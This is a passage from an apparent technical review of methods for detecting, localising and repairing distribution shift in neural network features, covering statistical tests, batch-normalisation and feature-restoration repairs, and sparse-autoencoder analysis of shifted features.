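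If some patients supply several slides, the unit to resample is the patient. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) resamples patients rather than individual breast images because images from one patient share anatomy, acquisition geometry and pathology. The choice of unit can change the conclusion. According to *Analyzing nested experimental designs*, treating several microscope views of one specimen as independent can give a very different p-value from averaging them first.

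The bootstrap shows how uncertain a distance is, but it is a poor test of whether there is any shift. Every resampled distance is positive, so the interval will exclude zero even when nothing has changed. Shuffling the "source" and "target" labels of whole slides gives a better test. Each shuffle produces a largest gap over all 512 features, and the threshold is the value that only 5% of these largest gaps exceed. This method accounts for correlation between patches and between features, so no Bonferroni correction is needed.

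Shuffling also shows when there are too few slides. Six slides, three per side, can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, no matter how many patches the slides contain.

### Comparing the source domains with one another

Even if a hospital supplies enough slides to show beyond doubt that its features differ from those of the source data, the difference may be unremarkable, since any two hospitals probably differ somewhat.

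*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes the same difficulty in an experiment with one treated rat, one untreated rat, and 100 cells measured in each. Even with 200 measurements, we cannot separate the effect of the treatment from ordinary differences between two rats. A target hospital is like a single rat. Adding slides makes the estimate for that hospital more precise, but it doesn't show how much hospitals normally vary.

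Labelled data from several source domains can show how much each feature normally varies between domains. Four source hospitals form six pairs, and each pair gives a distance for every feature. Suppose that for one feature the KS distance between source hospitals ranges from 0.05 to 0.15, and the target hospital differs from them by 0.12. For another feature, the source hospitals differ by at most 0.03, and the target again differs by 0.12. The two target gaps may be equally statistically significant, but only the second is unusually large compared with the differences between source hospitals.

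Every comparison should use the same number of slides, because small samples inflate the distances. Suppose there are four source hospitals and one target, and each of the five is scored by its average distance from the other four. Even if the target is an ordinary hospital, it will have the highest score one time in five. Reaching the 5% level would take nineteen source hospitals. With three or four, the baseline is a guide to what is normal, not a formal test.

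Training the model on all the source hospitals can also bias the comparison, because the model may have learned to ignore the differences between them. A new hospital could then stand out only because the model has never trained on its slides. Holding out the source slides used in the comparison does not fix this, because the model has still trained on others with the same stain and scanner. A fairer baseline leaves out one source hospital at a time, retrains the model on the rest, and measures the shift to the hospital left out. This baseline works for summaries of a layer, such as the representation shift, but not for individual features, because feature 17 in one trained network need not correspond to feature 17 in another.

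Because the source data are labelled, one can also measure each retrained model's accuracy on the hospital left out of its training, and so check whether shifts of the ordinary size reduced accuracy.

### How often the tests detect a shift

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton made the standard early comparison of these tests in *Failing Loudly* (2018). They made known changes to test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They added noise at three strengths, rotated, shifted and zoomed the images, removed examples of one class, and made adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They then ran the tests on between 10 and 10,000 target images.

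The researchers also varied the representation they tested, using raw pixels, several kinds of compressed image, a trained classifier's class probabilities, and its final predictions. Lipton and colleagues had already used classifier outputs to detect label shift. When a representation had several dimensions, Rabanser and colleagues either ran a KS test on each with a Bonferroni correction, or ran one joint test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar images are within and between the two sets. They also trained a domain classifier and checked whether it did better than chance on held-out images. The table shows the share of shifts that some of these combinations detected at the 5% level.

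| What the test used | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, separate KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, separate KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, joint MMD test | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as joint ones despite the heavy correction for multiple testing. This is encouraging for feature-by-feature comparison, but their classifier had only ten outputs, so the correction was far milder than it would be for a hidden layer. Detection also depended heavily on the size of the shift. With 100 images, the KS tests on class probabilities detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, the weakest noise went undetected nine times in ten, so a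 non-significant result is only weak evidence that the data have not shifted.

A detectable difference also did not necessarily reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, into source data (angles from 0° to 175°) and target data (180° to 355°). The tests clearly detected the difference, and they correctly detected none when the researchers shuffled all the angles together. Yet the classifier was as accurate on the target angles as on the source angles.

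The tests also found a shift between MNIST's own training and test images, although that split is supposed to be random. This was apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The shift was also harmless, even though a KS test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$.

### Outputs or hidden features

The evidence is mixed on whether hidden features carry more information about a shift than the network's class probabilities. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) ran KS tests on both, using a ResNet-50 and photographs from ImageNet. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked a shifted batch of images above an unshifted one, where 50% is chance. With 10 images per batch, the last hidden layer scored 72% and the class probabilities 61%. The class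 probabilities did better with larger batches, scoring 89% against 75% with 100 images and 100% against 86% with 1,000.

Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, got better results from inside the network by condensing a layer before testing it. Their method multiplies each activation entering the layer by each weight it meets, which gives one number per connection. It averages these numbers over the training images of each class, then measures how far a new image is from each class average. With ten classes, each image has ten distances, and the KS tests compare the source and target histograms of each distance. On clean digits, a histogram of one of these distances has a peak near zero, presumably made up of images that belong to the class. When the researchers added noise to half the images, the peak shrank substantially.

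Across several image collections and kinds of shift, this method detected an average of 41% of shifts with 100 images and 80% with 1,000, compared with 25% and 59% for class probabilities. When Arnal and colleagues compared clean images with other clean images, false alarms stayed below 5%.

The two studies may disagree partly because they ran different numbers of tests, though their datasets and shifts also differed. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested each of the 2,048 features in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, while MAGDiff requires only ten tests. When Arnal and colleagues added the class probabilities to their ten distances, the results were unimpressive, which they attributed to the stricter Bonferroni correction. Condensing the activations into ten distances also means that a shift in one of them no longer identifies a particular feature.

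MAGDiff also detected blurring of the digits, which hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. With the strongest blur on half the images and samples of 100, it detected the shift 92% of the time, compared with only 5% for class probabilities. The more sensitive test is better for finding out that a scanner is out of focus, but most of its alarms in this case would be a distraction to someone deciding whether to trust the predictions.

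### Small batches in a monitoring system

A monitoring system often has to detect a shift from only a few dozen images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested free software for this task, with drones in mind. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others, using only the classes that the collections share. The shift lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections, UCMerced.

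The researchers took the activations just before the readout and tested them in batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. The tests generally detected the shift more often in larger batches. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative curves, while KS takes only the largest gap. For the ResNet-18 on UCMerced, Cramér–von Mises had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares histograms bin by bin, rarely detected the shift in small batches. These rankings varied with the model and the target collection, so they don't establish one best test. The rates also cover only shifted batches, so a test that flagged every batch would score 100%.

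Sixteen images is very few for a KS test on a whole layer. With a Bonferroni correction over the 512 features of a ResNet-18, the test detects a shift only if the source and target cumulative distributions of at least one feature differ by more than 0.5 at some point, even with unlimited source images. With 64 target images, the threshold falls to about 0.27. Waiting for a larger batch lowers it further but delays the alarm, and Almansour and Tonguz point out that this delay can matter in a search-and-rescue flight. Methods that score each image separately avoid the wait, but on the same shift the best of them ranked a shifted image above an ordinary one only 77% of the time.

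Frames from a real flight would also not be independent. Sixteen consecutive frames may all show the same stretch of beach, in which case they provide little more information than one image.

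## Finding the layer where the shift enters, and testing the finding by repair

Each layer of a network computes its features from the layer before, so one shifted feature near the input can cause hundreds of shifts in later layers. A list of shifted features is more useful if it shows where the shifts begin. The obvious way to find out is to compare source and target activations layer by layer and look for the first layer with a marked difference. This layer may be where the model first responds differently to the target data, and so the part to correct.

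A layer's activations may shift without doing harm, so histograms alone cannot confirm that the layer is causing the problem. A better test is to change only that layer and see whether the later activations and the model's accuracy recover.

### Uneven shifts in AlexNet's first layer

Aljundi and Tuytelaars pointed out that a filter in an image classifier can be useful on every dataset and still respond differently from one dataset to the next. This applies to early filters, which people in 2016 usually left alone when adapting a classifier to new data. They retrained the last layers instead, reasoning that early filters detect edges, colours and textures, which occur in all images, while later filters respond to particular kinds of object.

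The experiment started with an AlexNet that could already recognise a thousand kinds of object and trained it further on product photographs of office equipment from Amazon's website. It then compared these photographs with two target sets. The first contained webcam images, which differed in several ways at once, because the objects looked different and the backgrounds were no longer plain white. The second contained the Amazon photographs converted to greyscale, so only the colour had changed.

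Aljundi and Tuytelaars used the per-filter classifiers described earlier to estimate an $\mathcal{H}$-divergence for every filter in every convolutional layer. The first layers had higher divergences than the later ones. Within the first layer, some filters responded almost identically to both datasets and others very differently. No filter in the later layers responded as similarly to both datasets as the closest-matching filters in the first. They attribute this to the shifted input that the later layers receive from the first.

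The filters differ on the grey images because they combine the colour channels differently. A filter that subtracts green from red gives zero everywhere, because the two channels are equal, while one that adds all three channels and looks for edges gives nearly the same response as before.

### Rebuilding the shifted filters

Aljundi and Tuytelaars then tried to repair the first layer without retraining. Their method, filter reconstruction, replaces the output of badly shifted filters with a prediction based on the other filters.

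For each filter, the method takes its response $y$ at one position in a source image and predicts it from the responses $x_1, \dots, x_{96}$ of all the first-layer filters at that position, including the filter itself. It chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \Delta_j\,|\beta_j| ,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the KL divergence between filter $j$'s source and target histograms, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the second term, each filter would simply predict itself. The penalty makes it costly to rely on a filter that has shifted, so a badly shifted filter may end up with a coefficient of zero for itself. In that case the method fits an ordinary regression on the filters that kept non-zero coefficients, and passes the prediction to the second layer in place of the real response. On grey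 images this amounts to guessing what a colour filter would have given from the responses of the brightness and edge filters.

To check whether the first layer was the right place for the repair, they also tried repairing only the second layer and only the third. They added another target set, from a digital SLR camera.

| Target images | No repair | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
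| Amazon in grey | 94.8% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Webcam | 60.5% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Digital SLR | 65.8% | 67.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

The grey images give the clearest result. The only shift is the missing colour, and repairing the first layer removes about two fifths of the errors, while repairing the third removes none. However, the grey images are apparently copies of the photographs the network had trained on, which would help explain why its accuracy was already so high.

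The Webcam result is much weaker evidence. The set contains 795 images, so a gain of 1.5 percentage points is about twelve images. Even after the repair, 38% of the predictions are wrong, so this correction can't fix most of the errors. Aljundi and Tuytelaars expect that fixing some of them will require changes to the last layers. First-layer repair also helped in three other transfers. The largest gain was on traffic signs photographed in the dark, where accuracy rose from 75% to 80%.

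### Why layers are hard to compare

The repair experiment is better evidence than the divergences that prompted it, because divergences from different layers are not directly comparable. Each first-layer classifier received 3,025 numbers per image, but in AlexNet's standard design, second-layer maps have 729 positions and third-layer maps have only 169.

A linear classifier with enough inputs can separate two sets of images even if nothing distinguishes them. The Amazon and Webcam sets together contain about 3,600 images. With 3,025 inputs, a linear classifier could almost certainly separate that many randomly labelled images perfectly, but with 169 inputs it could reliably separate only about 300. Aljundi and Tuytelaars do not mention holding out any images. If they measured each classifier's error on its own training images, this effect would have inflated the first-layer divergences. Some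 first-layer filters scored low, which suggests that the effect was not overwhelming, but it could still account for part of the difference between layers.

Holding images out would not make the layers fully comparable either, because a classifier with a 55 by 55 map can detect Amazon's white background in the corners of the image in finer detail than one with a 13 by 13 map. The unevenness within the first layer is a more reliable finding, because all 96 of its filters have maps of the same size.

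Each layer is a fixed function of the one before, so any difference between the domains must already exist in the input images and does not originate at the layer where the shift seems to "enter". By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two domains' joint distributions over a whole layer, if it could be measured, would never increase from one layer to the next.

Single-feature histograms don't follow this rule, and the gaps between them can grow or shrink with depth. In the earlier example of two features with identical histograms, the shift became visible only in their sum. If a neuron in the second layer adds them, a layer-by-layer comparison of histograms would place the start of the shift there, although it was already present in the first layer. A 2026 study with sparse autoencoders, described in the next section, found larger gaps in later layers. The first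 layer with a marked gap is therefore the first where single features reveal the shift, which may have entered earlier.

A fair comparison between layers should use the same measure for every feature, such as the KS distance between per-image averages. Dividing each layer's distance by the usual distance between source domains in that layer also helps, since some layers vary more than others on ordinary data.

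In *AutoDIAL*, Carlucci, Porzi and colleagues (2017) avoided choosing a distance by letting training determine how much correction each layer needs. They added layers that standardise source and target features, each with a learned setting $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, the two domains share a mean and variance, and at 1 each domain uses its own. After training, the lower layers had values closer to 1, meaning they needed more correction. Carlucci and colleagues take this as agreeing with Aljundi and Tuytelaars, but in AlexNet they adjusted only the last three layers and kept all five convolutional layers frozen. In a deeper network, they froze the first three blocks. Their results therefore suggest a trend among the later layers but do not test the first layer.

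### Replacing the batch-normalisation statistics

Many networks allow a simple repair that requires no training. A batch-normalisation layer takes each feature $z$ and computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu_S}{\sigma_S} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation on source data and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Adaptive Batch Normalisation, or AdaBN, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ with the same figures from the target data.

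Suppose a feature averages 4 on source data and a new scanner adds 1 to it everywhere. Its target average is 5, so subtracting 5 instead of 4 cancels the change exactly. The same correction removes any change that multiplies a feature by a positive constant and adds another constant. It cannot undo a change in the shape of the histogram, such as two peaks merging into one.

The amount of accuracy AdaBN recovers helps diagnose the shift. Eastwood and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on patches from one CAMELYON17 hospital and tested it on four others. Its accuracy was 99.3% at the first hospital and averaged 55.8% at the others, where guessing would give about 50%. AdaBN raised that average to 84.0%. Much of the loss apparently came from changes in the mean and spread of individual features, which fits a difference in staining or scanning.

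AdaBN did much less for the office photographs. Carlucci and colleagues quote results for the Inception-BN network on six transfers between the Amazon, Webcam and SLR sets, where average accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.7%. Eastwood and colleagues argue that these sets differ partly by concept shift, because "desk chair" covers different objects in each. AdaBN corrects the statistics of existing features, so it cannot add features for chairs the network never learned to recognise.

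### Feature Restoration

Feature Restoration, the method of Eastwood and colleagues, matches whole histograms where AdaBN matches only means and variances. It works as follows.

1. Train the model on source data in the usual way. Then save the soft histogram of every feature just before the readout, and of every class score.
2. For the target data, make a copy of the model and freeze its readout.
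3. Pass a batch of target images through the copy and build their histograms with the source bins.
4. Add up the differences between the source and target histograms.
5. Adjust the layers below the readout by gradient descent to reduce this total, and repeat with new batches.

The total in the fourth step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} D_{SKL}\big(\pi^S_{z_d}, \pi^T_{z_d}\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{SKL}\big(\pi^S_{a_k}, \pi^T_{a_k}\big),$$

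where $D_{SKL}$ is the symmetric KL divergence, $\pi^S_{z_d}$ and $\pi^T_{z_d}$ are the source and target histograms of feature $d$, and $\pi^S_{a_k}$ and $\pi^T_{a_k}$ are those of the score for class $k$. No target labels appear in it.

The readout stays fixed because the method aims to recover the features the readout learned to use. If feature 17 responded to enlarged nuclei on the old scanner, the method tries to make it respond to them on the new one too, so that the readout's old weights for that feature are still correct.

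### Repairing from the bottom up

Feature Restoration adjusts every layer below the readout at once. Eastwood and colleagues suspected that this does unnecessary damage. If an image is only brighter, the first layer can learn to find the same edges in it, and the later layers need not change. Their second method, Bottom-Up Feature Restoration (BUFR), has the same objective but at first adjusts only the first block of layers. After 30 passes through the target data, it also unfreezes the second block, then the third, and so on.

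They tested both methods on EMNIST-DA, a dataset they made by altering images of handwritten letters and digits in 13 ways. Some alterations add fog, blur or stripes, and others place coloured characters on backgrounds such as bricks or grass. The classifier had three convolutional layers and two linear ones, and sorted images into 47 characters. The table shows the average accuracy over all 13 shifts, the accuracy on the hardest shift (a sky background), and the results for CAMELYON17.

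| | EMNIST-DA, all shifts | EMNIST-DA, sky | CAMELYON17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data, no shift | 89.4% | 89.4% | 99.3% |
| Target data, no repair | 29.5% | 3.8% | 55.8% |
| AdaBN | 46.2% | 3.7% | 84.0% |
| Feature Restoration | 74.4% | 15.3% | 89.5% |
| BUFR | 86.1% | 84.6% | 89.7% |

On EMNIST-DA, BUFR recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and came close to the 86.8% achieved by training on labelled target images. With only five unlabelled images of each character, it reached 78.0%, while Feature Restoration reached 50.8%. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Eastwood and colleagues used labelled target images to choose the learning rates. A user without labels would have to choose them another way.

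The most direct evidence of where a shift enters the network comes from placing the characters on a background of crystals. Before any repair, the sampled features in every layer had changed considerably, so the histograms did not clearly show where the problem started. When Eastwood and colleagues adjusted only the first layer, the histograms in all the later layers returned almost to their source shapes, because those layers had been working normally on abnormal input.

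This is stronger evidence than a gap in the first layer alone. If correcting one layer restores the others while their weights stay fixed, the shifts in those layers must have depended on the corrected layer's output. If the correction used the usual objective, which covers only the last features and the class scores, nothing directly forced the layers in between to return to normal.

This does not show that the first layer is the only place where a repair could work. Testing that would require comparable repairs at each layer in turn, as Aljundi and Tuytelaars did on a small scale. Royer and Lampert, cited by Eastwood and colleagues, retrained one layer at a time and found that an early or intermediate layer was often a better choice than the last. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that the best layers to retrain depend on the kind of shift.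 For image corruptions, retraining early layers can work better than retraining later layers or the whole network.

The CAMELYON17 results are weaker evidence of where the shift enters. Feature Restoration and BUFR did equally well there, so the order of repair made no measurable difference. The results also don't show that mismatched histograms caused the errors, because pseudo-labelling, which retrains the model on its own predictions and ignores the source histograms, reached 90.6% when it had more than 15,000 target patches per class. Matching histograms was more useful with little data. With 50 patches per class, BUFR reached 87.0% and pseudo-labelling reached 83.6%, no better than AdaBN.

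### What happened where the repair failed

Feature Restoration and BUFR minimise the same total, yet on the sky background Feature Restoration reached 15.3% accuracy and BUFR reached 84.6%. Feature Restoration may have failed because it got stuck before the histograms matched, or because it matched them with features that had the right distributions but the wrong meanings. The second possibility would be more worrying for anyone who uses histograms to diagnose shift, because the histograms would match even though the model was wrong about 85% of the time.

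The published appendices show matched histograms for the stripe shift and for impulse noise in small colour photographs, both of which BUFR repaired well. They show none for the sky shift, so they do not settle the question.

Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 43 to 58 percentage points for the sky shift after Feature Restoration. Accuracy rose only from 4% to 15%, so if the model was consistently overconfident, its average confidence rose from about 46% to about 73%. This indirectly suggests that the class scores moved towards their source histograms, which came from a confident model, but that many characters were still assigned to the wrong classes.

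A one-dimensional example from Eastwood and colleagues shows how that could happen. In the source data, one class has values spread evenly from −1.5 to −0.5, and the other has values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. The classifier assigns positive values to the second class. In the target data every value is 2 higher, so the classifier puts everything in the second class. Subtracting 2 restores both the histogram and the accuracy.

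If the classes are equally common, however, the histogram is symmetric, so subtracting 2 and then reversing the sign would match it just as well but get every answer wrong. Feature Restoration starts from the trained network and changes it gradually, which should usually lead to the simpler correction, though this is less certain when the shift is severe. BUFR limits the possible corrections by keeping the later layers fixed at first. With many features, there are more ways to match every marginal without restoring the joint distribution.

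Accuracy can also recover while the histograms stay different. On the stripe shift, SHOT-IM, which trains the network to make confident and varied predictions on the target images, raised accuracy from 15.4% to 83.9%, close to BUFR's 87.1%. But the network's feature histograms still did not match the source. The network had learned other features that worked with the old readout. Its confidence was less reliable than with BUFR, with a calibration error of 16 percentage points compared with 4.

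EMNIST-DA consists of altered copies of known images, so Eastwood and colleagues could check more directly whether adaptation had restored the original features. They measured the distance between the features of each clean image in the original network and those of its altered copy in the adapted network. Averaged over all the shifts, this distance was 3.2 before any repair, 2.9 with SHOT-IM, 1.8 with Feature Restoration and 1.2 with BUFR.

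This paired comparison needs no labels and can detect a repair that matches the histograms but scrambles the features. A hospital could run the same check by scanning a few slides on both the old and new machines. If the repair has worked, each patch should have nearly the same features in both scans.

### Shifts that an early repair cannot undo

Bottom-up repair (BUFR) performed poorly when handwritten digits were moved to a different position in the image, one of 15 alterations in the MNIST-C dataset. Accuracy on the moved digits was 64.6% without adaptation, 64.5% with BUFR and 76.7% with Feature Restoration. On each of the other 14 alterations, BUFR did slightly better than Feature Restoration.

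The network's design probably explains this. A convolutional filter responds the same way to a digit wherever it appears, so moving the digit hardly changes the filter's histogram over all positions. The first linear layer has separate weights for each position, so the move disrupts its output. Adjusting the small filters in the first layer cannot move the digit back more than a few pixels. Here the comparison between the two methods points to a later layer, and the first layer's histograms would probably have looked normal.

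These methods apply only to measurement shift, where the old features would still give the right answers if the network could recover them. Eastwood and colleagues illustrate this limit with VisDA-C, whose source images are computer renderings and whose target images are photographs. The source class "person" contains only two synthetic people, shown from different angles and in different light. A network can learn to recognise those two figures without learning what people look like, and restoring its features will not help it with photographs of anyone else. A network trained from scratch on the renderings was 10.4% accurate on the photographs, and neither repair raised its accuracy above 17%.

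Networks first trained on a large collection of real photographs did better. Feature Restoration raised their accuracy from 47.0% to 73.7%, but SHOT, a fuller version of SHOT-IM that can learn new features, reached 82.9%.

### What forced matching does when the classes change

Some of that difference arose instead because cars make up 8% of the source images in VisDA-C and 19% of the target images. A feature that responds to cars should therefore be active more often on the target data, and its histogram should differ. Feature Restoration treats this correct difference as an error and adjusts the network to remove it.

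If the method succeeded so completely that the model again labelled only 8% of images as cars, at least 11 of every 19 cars would receive the wrong label. If a pathology classifier trained with 10% tumour patches were used where half the patches are tumour, and it still labelled only 10% as tumour, it would miss at least four in five tumour patches. AdaBN can cause a milder version of this problem, since a larger share of tumour patches also changes a feature's average.

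Eastwood and colleagues tested the effect by dropping and repeating images until every class was equally common in both domains. Feature Restoration's accuracy then rose from 73.7% to 82.8%, while SHOT's rose from 82.9% to 85.0%. Most of the gap between the two methods disappeared, although the images also changed a little. Balancing the target classes requires their labels, so it can be used to explain the failure but not to fix it on unlabelled data.

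The same caution applies to the smaller CAMELYON17 tests, which used a fixed number of patches per class. A hospital with unlabelled slides could not arrange that balance. Eastwood and colleagues recommend their method when there is outside reason to expect the same class proportions in the source and target data, such as when a new hospital has different equipment but a similar cancer rate.

Forced matching also makes the histograms weaker evidence. Similar histograms before a repair are at least a mild sign that the features are working normally, but after a repair designed to make them similar, they show only that the procedure succeeded in matching them. Evidence that the model works correctly again has to come from something the procedure did not optimise, such as a small labelled sample or slides scanned on both machines.

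### Following the layers during training

The methods so far compare activations in a network whose weights are already fixed. *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) compares source and target activations across checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at successive points in training. Training can keep improving accuracy on source data after it has begun to reduce accuracy on target data. The method tries to find the point where target accuracy starts to fall, using as few as five unlabelled target images.

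Five images are far too few for a histogram of each feature. Guiroy and colleagues therefore reduce each layer to four numbers, which are averages over all its features:

- the mean activation;
- the square of each feature's mean;
- the square of the activations;
- the product of the activations of two different features.

They calculate these numbers on source and target data at every checkpoint. While a number moves in the same direction on both, they assume that training on the source also helps on the target. When the two values start to move in opposite directions, they select the checkpoint just before the split.

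The direction of change predicted target accuracy better than the distance between the two domains did. In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of birds was tested on recognising handwritten characters. From the start of training, the source and target values in the first layer moved closer together while accuracy on the characters was already falling. Someone who tracked only the distance would have concluded that the network was becoming better suited to the target.

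In small networks with four convolutional layers, choosing a checkpoint this way recovered on average 48% of the accuracy lost by choosing the checkpoint with the best source accuracy. Guiroy and colleagues also retrained the readout of ConvNeXt-L, an image network with about 200 million parameters, for food photographs. Their checkpoint reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for the usual choice and 44.5% for the best available. On satellite images, the usual choice was already the best, and their method did about 0.3 percentage points worse.

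Guiroy and colleagues found that the strongest divergence between source and target could occur in any layer of the small networks, though it was more common in the early ones. Their comparison avoids the problem of map size because it uses the same four numbers for every layer and compares them by correlation, which has no units. But averaging over a whole layer hides which features are responsible, and they selected a checkpoint without trying to repair the layer they had identified. Their method also needs the saved checkpoints, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier will rarely have.

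## What a shifted feature responds to and whether the output depends on it

Comparing histograms gives a distance for each numbered feature. Suppose filter 212 of a tumour classifier has shifted more than any other. The shift may be harmless if the filter responds to the bare glass around the tissue, but many predictions may be wrong if it responds to enlarged nuclei and the readout depends on it. The distance is the same in both cases, so one also has to find out what the filter detects and how much it affects the output.

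### Reading a feature from its strongest examples

The usual way to find out what a feature detects is to sort the inputs by activation and look at the top of the list. If the 25 patches that activate a filter most all show crowded, dark nuclei, the filter probably responds to those. This requires no labels, so it works on target data too. Each domain needs its own list, because if the filter is more active on the target, nearly all the top patches in a pooled list will come from the target.

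The two lists may suggest different meanings. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model, and read the ten from each collection that most activated a neuron in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about what a song meant. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

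They explain this partly by where BERT places the sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and sentences close together tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one corner of a collection's region and share a theme, even if that direction does not encode it. Randomly chosen directions produced a pattern in 82% of cases, about as often as real neurons (80%), while random sets of ten sentences did so in only 14%. A clear theme among the top examples is thus weak evidence that the neuron detects it.

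It helps to write the activation next to each example. If a filter responds to calcium deposits and the target slides contain none, the top target patches will show whatever else activates it most strongly. Top activations of 9 on the source and 3 on the target would suggest this. If the top activations reach 9 on both but the patches show different things, the filter responds strongly to both kinds of patch.

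Top examples also come from only one end of the histogram. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) automatically names neurons in image networks. The names matched each neuron's top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. If a histogram has shifted in the middle, it is better to look at inputs from the bins whose counts changed. In the earlier four-bin example, the upper two bins grew from 20% of inputs to 40%, so patches from those bins in both domains would show what the extra inputs contain.

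### How a sparse autoencoder separates mixed concepts

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because a network can represent more concepts than a layer has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in several combinations. This arrangement is called superposition, and Zhang and Wang (2026) describe it in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* as the original reason for building sparse autoencoders.

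Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. Nuclei raise neuron 1's activation by 1, blood raises neuron 2's by 1, and ink raises both by 0.7. If neuron 1 is more active on target data, the target slides may have more nuclei or more ink, and we can't tell which from neuron 1's histogram alone.

An SAE tries to give each concept its own latent. It takes the layer's list of activations $v$ and computes

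$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(v-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat v = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

The first step, the encoder, turns $v$ into $m$ latents, usually many more than the layer has neurons. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the original list by adding up one fixed direction $d_i$ per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activation. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the directions to minimise

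$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active latents. If both neurons read 0.7, the SAE could reconstruct them as 0.7 of nuclei plus 0.7 of blood, for a total activation of 1.4, or as ink alone, for a total of 1, which the penalty favours. The directions usually have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. Training needs no labels, either with this penalty or in the top-k SAE, a common variant that instead keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

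### Comparing latents between two datasets

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE histograms to describe how two image collections differ. For each latent, it builds one histogram per collection and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each histogram to their midpoint. This divergence stays finite when a bin is empty in one collection, which avoids the main difficulty with plain KL, and it cannot exceed 0.69 nats. It is about 0.03 in the four-bin example. *LatentDiff* ranks the latents by this divergence and uses the difference in means to tell which collection activates each latent more.

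To test the method, Flora and colleagues built pairs of photograph collections that differed in only about 5% of images. For example, both collections might show dogs in many settings, with dogs and motorcycles together only in the first and dogs and surfboards together only in the second. The SAE's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct word, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method that captions the images. They point out that the comparison may miss a difference if the SAE has no latent for it.

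The number of active latents can also change. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model and its SAEs on simple stories without typing errors. Text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct latents in the sixth layer than the clean version. A top-k SAE could not show such an increase within a single token, because it always keeps only the k most strongly activated latents. A new pattern that strongly activates one latent can therefore push another to zero, even though the second latent's concept is still present.

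Some latents are also near-duplicates, with almost the same decoder direction. If activity moves from one to the other, both histograms shift while the network's own activations hardly change. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were more often duplicated and less interpretable. These latents are also likely to rank high when sorted by plain Wasserstein distance, because their activations are large.

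Because there are thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model label them, then score how well each label predicts activations on other text. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found these scores unreliable. When they resampled examples from the same text collection, the ten best-scoring latents did not reliably overlap with the previous ten on three of the four scores tested. Scores also changed between collections. This could mean that a latent is specific to one kind of text, but the researchers doubt that this explains the changes they saw between two general collections of web text. A lower label score on target text therefore does not necessarily mean that the latent's meaning has changed. Scoring the label on a second sample of source text would show how much of the drop could be chance.

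### Labels that fit shifted images less well

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels learned on source images still apply after a shift. They trained a top-k SAE on each of four layers of an image classifier, using ImageNet photographs as source data. For each latent, they gave GPT-5.5 the 25 source images with the highest activations and asked it to name what the images had in common.

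They then took 200 source images, 200 images of unfamiliar things, and 200 images with a different appearance, such as blurred photographs. For each image, they looked up the most active latents in each layer, and GPT-5.5 judged whether those latents' labels fitted the image. The labels fitted source images more often than either kind of shifted image, and the difference was larger in later layers.

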